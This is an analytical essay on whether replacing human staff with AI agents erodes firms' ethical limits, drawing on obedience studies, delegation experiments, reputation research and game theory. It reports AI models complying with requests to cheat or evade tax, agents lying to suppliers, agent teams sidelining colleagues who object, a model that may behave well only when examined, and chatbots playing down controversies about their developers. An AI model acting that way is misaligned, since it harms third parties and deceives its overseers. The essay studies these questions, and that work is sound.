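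This is weak evidence about ethical limits. Survey answers suggested that the Mechanical Turk workers took the message to mean the employer would treat them fairly, so a firm that treated its staff well but cheated its customers might get the same discount. People may also give up more pay on a job that lasts a few hours than in a permanent one. But if the effect is real, a firm with a bad reputation pays more for labour, and this penalty disappears when AI does the work, because developers generally charge honest and dishonest deployers the same price for a model.

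The invented firm from the first section kept its limit because dropping it would have brought a net gain of only 2 per period, or 10 over five periods, against a removal cost of 12. Its staff accounted for 2 of the losses in each period, so if AI agents that never refused took over all the work, the net gain would rise to 4 per period, or 20 in total, and the firm would drop the limit. If the firm's chance of a fine also fell by 17% because no employee could report it, the total would be nearly 22. This last figure assumes that nobody else would have exposed the same misconduct later.

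### Most people obey

Replacing human staff with AI matters less if people rarely refuse improper instructions. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the men didn't know that, and 26 of them continued to the highest level. In a later version, participants only helped with the procedure while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. In another version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused first, and only 4 of 40 continued to the end.

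Nobody has a reliable count of how often soldiers refuse unlawful orders, because most refusals leave no record. One of the best-documented cases involves German police. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes how in July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101 offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów. About a dozen of the roughly 500 men accepted at once. Others dropped out after the killing began, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of those ordered to shoot continued.

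What a minority of refusers can achieve depends on the act. One whistleblower can expose a fraud, but the men who dropped out at Józefów did not stop the massacre. Seizing power is somewhere in between, because it requires the cooperation of many people, each of whom could refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the army, the police and the civil service, whose members might refuse to help. They call this reliance on an "imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny, and warn that obedient AI agents would weaken it.

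### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that directly compared people and AI models. In most of them, participants saw and reported the results of ten die rolls. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

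In the first experiment, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine report for them. The results depended heavily on how people instructed the machine.

| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| People reported their own rolls | About 95% |
| People told a machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| People chose example data to train a machine | About 50% |
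| People set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did. Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Writing the rule "if I roll a 2, report a 6" makes the lie explicit, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. Many deployers likewise give AI agents a goal without spelling out how to reach it. The agents that lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench, for example, had only been told to maximize profits.

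The next experiments tested the agents. In the die game, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine agent, and another 975 people acted as the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked other people.

Human and AI agents both almost always followed honest instructions. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents complied with 42% of requests and OpenAI's GPT-4 with 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The people who refused gave up a bonus for following instructions. In a further test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%.

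A second game involved tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 complied with 61%. Both the people and the models complied less often than in the die game, but the gap between them remained wide.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did much less than a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, which worked best when placed at the end of the user's message. The warnings had the most effect on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. A developer could add specific prohibitions automatically, but would have to foresee every kind of cheating a user might ask for.

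The human figures may not apply to workplaces. A game was worth at most 60 cents to the person giving the instructions, and an agent who refused lost a small bonus rather than a job. Employees who need their jobs might obey more often. Milgram's participants did so even though they risked only the experimenter's disapproval. But the models may have treated the die game as harmless, since nobody outside the experiment lost anything.

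The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones refuse some requests of this kind. In Andon Labs' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud when the testers pushed it to, although it also lied to a supplier unprompted. This suggests that a model's willingness to follow an improper instruction depends a lot on what its developer trained it to recognize, so a compliance rate from one game is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other tasks.

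In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants could pick an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine than if it was a person. Tyler Cowen's argument that selection will favour well-behaved AI depends on few people wanting a ruthless assistant, but many participants wanted a dishonest one when its dishonesty earned them money.

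### What happens when agents divide the work

An employer can also get around refusals by dividing a task so that no one sees enough of it to object. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether this happens with AI in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a plan for a client whose problem resembled one that had gotten a real company into trouble with an American regulator. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

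In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It said its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities, who paid late fees and refinanced repeatedly. A single agent refused to target these borrowers and suggested fairer loans instead. But a team of agents proposed looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

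Another model graded the consultancy plans for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on average. Single agents also refused more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score. When the researchers repeated the comparison without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which plans came from teams also judged the teams' plans less ethical. The teams' plans scored higher as business proposals.

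The messages between the agents suggest two reasons for the gap. The first is that the manager agent split the task into pieces. Agents assigned to search the web or project revenues did so without considering who might be harmed, whereas a single agent given the whole request always considered the ethics explicitly.

The second is that agents ignored each other's objections. When one emailed its concerns, the others stopped writing to it and passed their work to agents that were still cooperating. The agent that wrote the final plan therefore received contributions mostly from agents that had no objection. Review by colleagues didn't reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's strategy for maximizing misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

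Human firms fail in the same way. The clerk who entered duplicate Medicare claims for the pharmacy didn't know what they were for, and Milgram's participants were more obedient when someone else gave the shocks. The finding about divided responsibility seems to carry over to AI because a program, like a clerk, has trouble recognizing the harm in a task when it sees only a fragment of it.

But unlike these agents, a human objector can go outside the organization. An employee whose colleagues stop answering emails still remembers what happened and can call a journalist. An agent in such a team can usually write only to the other agents, and it stops running when the task is finished.

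The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. The researchers tested five models, and the gaps of 2.92 and 2.27 points apply only to Opus 4.1. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5, with all scores rescaled to a 0–1 range.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy plans | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
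| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Better training apparently closed most of the gap in two kinds of task but none of it in the third. OpenAI's models showed no general gap, but this is only partly reassuring because GPT-4.1 gave unethical advice even when it worked alone, and the GPT-5 mini teams often failed to send their emails in the right format.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 teams that varied in size, hierarchy and who could write to whom, and none of these differences had much effect on the ethics scores. The scores rose with the share of agents that had not been told to ignore ethics. Testing each agent separately would have missed the problem, so a deployer that wants its agents to object will probably have to check what the whole team produces.

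### Refusing without fear

AI agents also have advantages over people in refusing improper instructions. A model has no salary or career to lose, so the retaliation that most named whistleblowers described would not deter it. If a developer trains a model well to refuse a certain act, every copy will tend to refuse it, even when an impatient boss makes the request. In one version of the sepsis task, Shen and colleagues explicitly permitted the agents to act unethically. Single agents running on Opus 4.1 still consistently refused to send patients home when that would endanger their lives, though teams were more willing to put the budget first.

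It is a drawback that copies act alike if the model is willing to comply. Suppose a hundred clerks know about a fraud and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If a hundred copies of one model all decide alike, the chance stays at 2%. A workforce of copies is therefore more reliable than people when the developer has foreseen the improper request, but probably less reliable when the developer hasn't.

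Deployers may also find it easier to get around a refusal by AI than a refusal by staff. A firm that fires an accountant for refusing to falsify the books has to find another, who may refuse too and may tell others about the request. A deployer whose model refuses can try a different model the same day. With an open-weight model, the deployer can remove the refusal by fine-tuning.

For developers, h is probably still high, because they need people who are hard to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google did not renew the contract. But staff don't always use this power to support oversight. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and the board agreed within days.

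This dependence on staff may not last. Claude already drafts most of Anthropic's code. Engineers who direct and check that work can still object to it, but as AI takes over more of the research, a company that wanted to weaken its model's limits would need fewer people's help.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

If deployers come to rely on AI agents instead of staff, the law could require the agents to refuse illegal instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI*, arguing that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it works for only within the law. They contrast this with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their employer, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. In the terms of the keep-or-drop condition, a henchman takes account of fines and lost business but adds nothing to h. It might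 also lower q, because it won't testify against its employer in return for a lighter sentence, and its memory may be erasable.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect substantial demand for AI henchmen, agents that will break the law for their users, if they are on sale. Users will see every legal limit on an agent as a drawback, so some will choose agents without those limits, and developers will have less reason to build agents that follow the law.

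The case for the proposal is strongest in government, where the threat of a lawsuit or prosecution is often weak. Suppose a prison warden punishes a prisoner by secretly withholding medicine, and the prisoner loses their sight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden for violating their constitutional rights. But an AI warden isn't a "person" under the relevant statute, and the state may be immune, so the prisoner might have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that, for high-stakes uses such as this, deployers should have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. The agent would have legal duties without having rights. They care most about core parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and don't insist on perfect obedience to every law.

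Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could accommodate such duties but doubts that developers can build agents that reliably fulfil them. An agent might learn to appear lawful during tests and behave differently once oversight weakens. This is a serious problem for any scheme that approves agents in advance, because a henchman also has good reason to behave well in front of an examiner. The Vending-Bench results make this worry more concrete, since Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to behave well mainly to avoid bad consequences. Hernandez Delgado recommends monitoring agents after deployment and restricting what they can do, as well as testing them.

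The objection applies to every ethical limit that developers train into agents, so it isn't a reason to prefer agents with no legal limits. But it means a certificate should not replace human staff who can see what the agents are doing and report it.

Other objections concern the law itself. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a worry that automatic compliance would amount to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as speed limits. An overcautious autonomous weapon might refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger the soldiers who depend on it. The law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale, which lawmakers did not have in mind when they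 wrote existing laws.

A law-following agent would also comply with orders that are lawful but wrong. In its dispute with the US Department of Defense, Anthropic ruled out two uses of Claude whether or not they were lawful. An agent limited only by the law would have had no reason to refuse either use if it was lawful.

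## Does reputation reward restraint in AI as it does in firms?

A firm whose staff go along with misconduct may still lose business when outsiders find out. That loss is the reputational penalty, r, in the keep-or-drop condition. Research on firms suggests that r is very large for some kinds of misconduct and close to zero for others, depending mostly on who got hurt.

### What lost trust costs a firm

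Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 cases between 1978 and 2002 in which American authorities acted against a firm for misstating its finances. The firms lost 38% of their stock-market value on average when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected the overvaluation caused by the false accounts, and another 9% of the loss reflected the fines and lawsuits that investors expected. Karpoff and colleagues attributed the remaining two thirds to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and investors would offer the firm worse terms in future.

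A firm that inflated its value by one dollar lost that dollar and about $3.08 more. Lost reputation made up $2.71 of the extra loss, and legal penalties only $0.36.

These figures cover only firms whose misconduct was discovered. If a firm counts a dollar of inflated value as a real gain for as long as nobody finds out, misreporting pays on average when the chance of exposure is below 1/(1 + 3.08), or about 25%. Nobody knows the real chance. The managers who falsify the accounts may also do better than their firms. Accounting Today's *Study finds cooking the books can pay off, caught or not* describes research on 237 cases from 2003 to 2015, in which more than half of the perpetrators may have gained personally even though investigators or investors discovered the fraud.

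Karpoff and colleagues calculated the reputational loss by subtracting all other losses from the total, so any error in those other losses affects the result. News of an American case also tends to emerge in stages, sometimes over years, and gets mixed up with other news about the firm. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoided much of this problem by using British cases. Until about 2011, British regulators usually announced nothing before they had finished an investigation and set the fine, and investors there hardly ever sued, so the market learned almost everything from a single announcement.

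Armour and colleagues began with 341 cases and kept 40 in which the firm was listed, the news hadn't leaked and no other big news came out at the same time. For each firm they calculated

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α and β describe how the firm's shares had moved with the market over roughly the previous year. If a share that normally tracks the market falls by 3% while the market falls by 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. They added up the abnormal returns for three days around the announcement and then subtracted any fine and compensation. The remaining loss averaged 1.41% of the firm's value, which is about nine times the average fine, or five times the fines and compensation together.

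### Victims who aren't customers

In 26 of the British cases, the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage policies or publishing misleading advertisements. In the other 14, it had harmed people who don't trade with it, for example when banks neglected the rules against money laundering. Shares fell by 2.62% in the first group. In the second, they rose by 0.24%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, even though the fines were larger relative to the firms' value.

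Pollution also mostly harms outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluting firms lost value when news of their violations broke, but that legal penalties could account for most of the loss. The paper covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova.

| Misconduct | Who was harmed | Fall in share value | Part due to lost trust |
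|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts (US) | Investors | 38% | About two thirds |
| Mis-selling, misleading advertisements, late announcements (UK) | Customers and investors | 2.62% | Nearly nine tenths |
| Weak money-laundering checks, market misconduct, faulty reporting (UK) | Third parties | None | None |
| Pollution (US) | Mostly third parties | 1.69% at the first allegation | About a fifth, possibly zero |

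The British result for third parties comes from only 14 cases, and its margin of error is wide enough that the true average could be a loss of nearly 2%. Half of the 14 were failures to report transactions properly, an offence unlikely to alarm customers. The pollution finding is better supported. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced it and found no significant reputational penalty in newer data either. It also found that legal penalties had shrunk relative to the value of the firms.

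Flammer (2013) found that American firms' share prices dropped significantly on news of environmental harm, and argued that outside pressure on firms had grown a lot since 1980. But investors also sell when they expect a fine, so a falling share price doesn't show that customers left.

The usual explanation for this pattern is that customers react to misconduct that threatens them, which can be true even if they care about other victims. When a bank cheats some customers, others learn that it might cheat them too, so they leave or demand better terms. Ordinary depositors learn nothing worrying about their own accounts if the bank launders a dictator's money. The people the dictator robbed may be furious, but they aren't the bank's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

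Many ethical limits in AI, such as a model's refusal to make a sexual image of somebody's classmate, also protect outsiders. If developers are like other firms in this respect, the market is likely to punish them for harming users but mostly ignore harm to anyone else.

### How users have reacted to developers' conduct

The share-price method isn't much help with the events of early 2026, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares then. The best available evidence comes from estimates of how many people use each company's app, along with a few experiments.

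Harm to users can be as mild as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If users preferred sycophantic models, competition would push developers to supply more sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested this by giving some participants an ordinary chatbot and others a more sycophantic one, without telling them which they had. Participants then rated the conversation and said whether they would want the same chatbot for a later task. If anything, they liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less.

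So a developer probably has little to gain by making its chatbot more flattering. But the paper notes that we would see the same result if developers had already adjusted their models to the level of flattery users like best. In that case, users' choices would keep flattery from increasing but wouldn't reduce it to a level that was good for them.

A scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a better test case for harm to third parties. In January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent and posted them on X, Musk's social network. The New York Times (2026) reported estimates that Grok had put millions of sexualized images on X within days. Indicator, a publication about online deception, cited a CNN report that the abuse followed a meeting at which Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image generation.

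Grok's monthly users rose 29% that month, from about 47 million in December to just over 60 million in January, and downloads rose 43%, according to Similarweb estimates that AIgazine published. This was Grok's fourth straight month of growth, so the scandal may not have caused the increase, and Grok might have grown faster without it. Some people may also have downloaded the app because of what it would do. But any loss of users was too small to stop the growth, much as the market barely reacted to banks that had been lax about money laundering.

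The global outcry still had an effect, and by 9 January xAI had restricted Grok's image generation (AP News, 2026). xAI may have been more worried about governments than about its users. An American rule requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint was due to take effect in May, though Indicator pointed out that victims would still have to find and report the pictures themselves.

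### The Pentagon dispute

The dispute over military use of Claude led to a much stronger public reaction. Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense on Friday, 27 February 2026, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department the next day. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that Saturday as on the Friday. It also estimated that Claude's American downloads doubled in two days and that its daily revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by about 60% (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States (Axios, 2026, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*).

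*Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats this surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may fit together better than critics had assumed. That is a reasonable reading of Anthropic's gains, but OpenAI lost very little. On the Sunday, ChatGPT had about 2% fewer daily US users than a week earlier.

The difference in size between the two apps explains how both things could be true. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60% while ChatGPT's shrank by only 1%. A few principled customers can therefore greatly reward a small company that keeps an ethical limit while barely penalizing a large company that doesn't. In the keep-or-drop condition, r is a loss to the company that drops the limit, so its rival's gain doesn't increase r.

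ChatGPT's position did weaken over the following months. Its share of the AI assistant market fell from above 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% on 31 May, according to Sensor Tower figures that Pearl (2026) reported alongside OpenAI's Pentagon deal in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*. But the decline began long before the deal. Another research company, Apptopia, estimated that ChatGPT's share of app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while that of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026). Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, pointed out that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users in June and that people were increasingly choosing Gemini. Google had played no part in the Pentagon dispute, so better products and wider distribution are more likely causes than ethics.

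It's also unclear from the download figures whether the angry users were defending other people or themselves. An American who uses a chatbot every day can easily imagine being a target of the mass surveillance that Anthropic had refused to allow, whereas the victims of autonomous weapons would mostly be strangers.

The Department of Defense was the customer that the limits restricted, and it punished Anthropic for keeping them. A reputation for restraint can lose a company business when the restraint applies to the buyer. A firm that wants an AI to refuse to cheat it may be less pleased when the AI refuses to cheat others on its behalf. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, many people preferred a dishonest agent when they would share in the gains.

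### Staff, belief and bad publicity

A developer's reputation also affects whom it can hire. *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a 'Failure'* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that all eleven of Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by June 2026. LeCun, a well-known AI researcher with a new project of his own, said that Musk would now find it very hard to hire top people. This belongs under h rather than r, but it fits the same pattern, because the reason LeCun gave was how Musk had treated the previous team, not what Grok had done to strangers. The founders themselves said little about why they left, and LeCun was not neutral, since he and Musk had been feuding publicly.

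Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's concern for safety gives it a different kind of commercial advantage. He thinks the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. He has some sympathy with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing. In April the company had called its model Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, and two months later it sold the public a version with safeguards, called Fable. Someone soon found a way around the safeguards. The government then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company disabled the model for all its customers.

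If Thompson is right, the advantage comes from the company's confidence that its own success is good for safety, not from customers rewarding restraint. That confidence lets the company compete hard without feeling that it has betrayed its principles. This could help a cautious developer survive, but it could also weaken particular limits, because a company that sees its own leadership as the safest outcome can use that belief to justify relaxing any limit that threatens its lead. An outsider would have trouble telling which was happening, since the company would sincerely describe its decisions as safe in both cases.

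A reputational penalty also requires people to hear about the misconduct, and many now get their information from chatbots. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about their own developers more than other controversies. A developer whose model answers questions about it therefore has some influence over what its customers learn, intended or not, whereas a carmaker that concealed a defect couldn't edit its customers' newspapers. Users can still consult another company's model or a newspaper, so this probably reduces r without eliminating it.

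### Agents that can change their names

Reputation can restrain an AI agent only if others recognize it the next time they deal with it. A firm has a registered name, premises, bank accounts and long-standing customers, and replacing all of these takes time and money. A deployer can rename an agent in a second, or put a different model behind the old name. In Vending-Bench Arena, pseudonyms were enough to hide which model ran which machine. A real supplier that had received a fake invoice from "Daniel" would have no obvious way to know that "Sarah", who wrote the next morning, was the same agent.

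If an offender can start again under a new name at a cost of c, the reputational penalty can't exceed c, because the offender would change names rather than accept a larger loss of trust. The invented firm in the first section kept its ethical limit when dropping it would have lost the firm 4 per period in trust, but dropped it when the loss was only 1. A deployer that can escape its agent's bad name for 1 per period has the same incentive as the firm in the second case, however angry its victims are.

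Taking a new name usually means getting worse terms, because people are wary of strangers. But honest newcomers get worse terms too, so a market that relies on this wariness penalizes them along with the dishonest ones. Ao and Wu mention older ways of making a promise credible, such as leaving a deposit that the offender forfeits or placing money in escrow. A deposit would work for AI agents too. If each new name required its own deposit, an offender couldn't avoid the loss by changing names.

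Another remedy is to make agents identify themselves. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, requires each agent to publish an "Agent Card" that describes its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. A supplier cheated by an agent would then know which company to complain to and which version to avoid.

But as Ao and Wu point out, the card doesn't certify any limits on the agent's behaviour. A partner can't reliably infer them from the provider's name either, because many developers let customers adjust some limits. Google lets businesses that build on Gemini change how strictly it filters harassment, hate speech, and sexual or dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms. Anthropic and OpenAI also combine fixed rules with behaviour that customers can change, so two agents with nearly identical cards could have quite different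 ethical limits.

Because AI models can be copied exactly, they could build a reputation much faster than a person can, provided that partners can verify the model's version and instructions. If a thousand copies of a model have dealt honestly under the same instructions, that is good evidence about the next copy, whereas one clerk's honesty is weak evidence about another's. But the reputation would not carry over to a new version. For example, a partner who trusted Fable 5 because Claude Opus 4.8 had been honest would have been relying on a different model's record.

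### What if everyone could see an agent's limits?

Ao and Wu's model assumes the opposite, that everyone can see exactly which limits an agent has. This encourages cooperation at first, but later it makes cooperative people rarer, and demand for the limited agent disappears.

The model uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating might mean sending the goods you promised, and defecting might mean sending junk. The table lists your earnings, using the values from Ao and Wu's illustration.

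| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Here T is a payoff, not the number of periods in the keep-or-drop condition. You earn more by defecting whatever the other person does, yet you would both be better off if you both cooperated than if you both defected.

There are two types of people. Selfish people care only about their earnings, so they always defect if they can. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction, b = 3, when both sides cooperate. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by cheating. But nobody can see which type a stranger is. If a conditional cooperator thinks the other person will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 6p and defecting is worth 5p + 1 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p reaches

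κ = (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S) = 1/(3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2

If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, they all defect out of caution. Everyone earns 1, and an observer couldn't tell the two types apart.

Now each person chooses an AI agent to play for them and sees the other's choice before the game begins. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unrestricted AI can also defect. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it will cooperate, whatever the person who chose it intends, so she cooperates too, even if her own AI is unrestricted.

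Suppose nobody else uses the moral AI yet, and a conditional cooperator is considering it. If she meets another conditional cooperator, the moral AI turns mutual defection (worth 1 to her) into mutual cooperation (worth 6), so she gains 5. If she meets a selfish person, she gets 0 instead of 1, so she loses 1. With a share x of conditional cooperators in the population, using the moral AI is worthwhile if 5x > 1 − x. The adoption cutoff is therefore

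(P − S)/(R + b − S) = 1/6

Between one sixth and one half, people cooperate only because the moral AI exists. This contradicts Hendrycks's argument that an agent with more options does at least as well as one with fewer, because here giving up an option changes how others behave. Using the moral AI is also a more reliable signal than people can send themselves. The economist Robert Frank suggested in 1987 that a conscience makes people's promises credible, but selfish people can learn to seem trustworthy. In Ao and Wu's basic model, a selfish person can't imitate a user of the moral AI without giving up the ability to cheat.

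### Why the demand disappears

Selfish people never choose the moral AI. They keep the ability to defect, and they earn 5 each time they meet somebody whose agent can't. Ao and Wu assume that types which earn more money become more common over time. The extra satisfaction of b doesn't count here, because it isn't money. Their formulas give the following results.

| Conditional cooperators | People using the moral AI | Average earnings of conditional cooperators | Average earnings of selfish people |
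|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, both types earn more than the 1 they would get without the moral AI. But selfish people gain more, so they become more common, and the population moves down the table until conditional cooperators make up only one sixth. The decline stops there because nobody uses the moral AI any more and everyone defects. If the moral AI had never existed, both types would have kept earning 1 and conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

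There are good reasons to doubt that this mathematical result would hold in a real market. Reputation normally depends on people remembering who cheated and returning to honest partners, but the model pairs people at random for a single encounter, so they can do neither. The model also doesn't specify how quickly people's preferences change. If they take generations to change, a decline in demand for today's moral AI is a more remote worry than a developer retraining its AI next month.

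Ao and Wu relax three of the assumptions. In the first extension, people see each other's AI only some of the time. If they see it half the time, the adoption cutoff doubles to one third. People therefore abandon the moral AI sooner, so it reduces the share of conditional cooperators by less.

In the second, the moral AI occasionally fails and leaves its user free to defect. A small failure rate makes the moral AI more popular, because others still trust it enough to cooperate and its users can sometimes protect themselves against a cheat. With a 10% failure rate, the cutoff falls from 16.7% to about 15.5%, so people keep using the moral AI for slightly longer and the number of conditional cooperators falls slightly further.

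### The right to refuse a partner

The third extension matters most because it lets either side refuse to deal after seeing the other's AI. If one side refuses, both earn a fixed amount, say 0.5. This creates a stable outcome in which everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, since an unrestricted AI would leave them without partners. Everyone earns 3, so neither type has an advantage and the erosion stops.

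But the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome, because refusing partners works badly for a small minority, even though it works well when almost everybody does it. Suppose conditional cooperators make up 10% of the population, all use the moral AI, and turn away everyone else. They refuse nine out of ten partners and earn 0.75 on average, while selfish people trade junk with each other and earn 0.95. With these payoffs, selfish people can have an advantage when conditional cooperators make up 8.3% to 16.7% of the population, a range in which the basic model had no erosion.

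A large marketplace could probably produce the better outcome by admitting only agents with a verified limit. Traders would then expect everyone else to have the limit, and a selfish trader would have to accept it or stay out. The marketplace would need a reliable way to check the limit, which an Agent Card doesn't provide. Firms have long done something similar by trading only through platforms or exchanges that impose rules on both sides.

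Even a perfect system of this kind would only cover limits that protect the other trader. A supplier has a reason to insist on an agent that can't lie to suppliers, but not on one that won't help to poison a river or make fake nude pictures of a stranger, and it might even get a better price from an agent that will. Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should penalize firms much more heavily for harming third parties than for harming customers, because reputation does so little to deter harm to third parties. The same reasoning applies to developers and deployers of AI agents, whose r is likely to be smallest for the limits that protect third parties.

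## Does faster competition make restraint harder to keep?

Reputation does little to deter firms from harming outsiders, so a firm that refuses to harm them often has to accept lower profits. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer argued that competition can eliminate the profits that pay for this restraint. In one of his examples, an employer who hires children pays lower wages and can charge lower prices. Rivals who refuse to hire children have to match those prices, so they earn less and may go out of business. Their owners may care about children as much as before, but they can no longer afford to refuse to hire them.

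Suppose a rival's misconduct cuts its costs by 5% and it passes the whole saving on to customers. A firm with a 20% profit margin can match the new price and keep its ethical limit, but a firm with a 3% margin would lose money doing so. This argument applies only to misconduct that cuts costs and that customers don't notice or don't mind. Shleifer also thought that competition might improve conduct in the long run, though that takes decades, because it makes societies richer and richer people are more willing to pay for ethics.

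Customers sometimes want a business to break the rules. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, so most drivers prefer a lenient inspector, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. These are correlations, but the loss of customers shows why a strict inspector would feel pressure to be lenient.

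The effect is much smaller in experiments. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave worse. They randomly chose 45 of the 95 designs and ran them with 18,123 participants. On average, competition worsened behaviour by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. In a random pair of one person who had competed and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would have behaved better about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The effect also varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so a single experiment is weak evidence.

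The experiments don't contradict Shleifer's argument, in which scrupulous firms lose money and shrink, so nobody's character has to change. The experiments are short and nobody in them goes bankrupt, so they measure whether competing changes how a person behaves.

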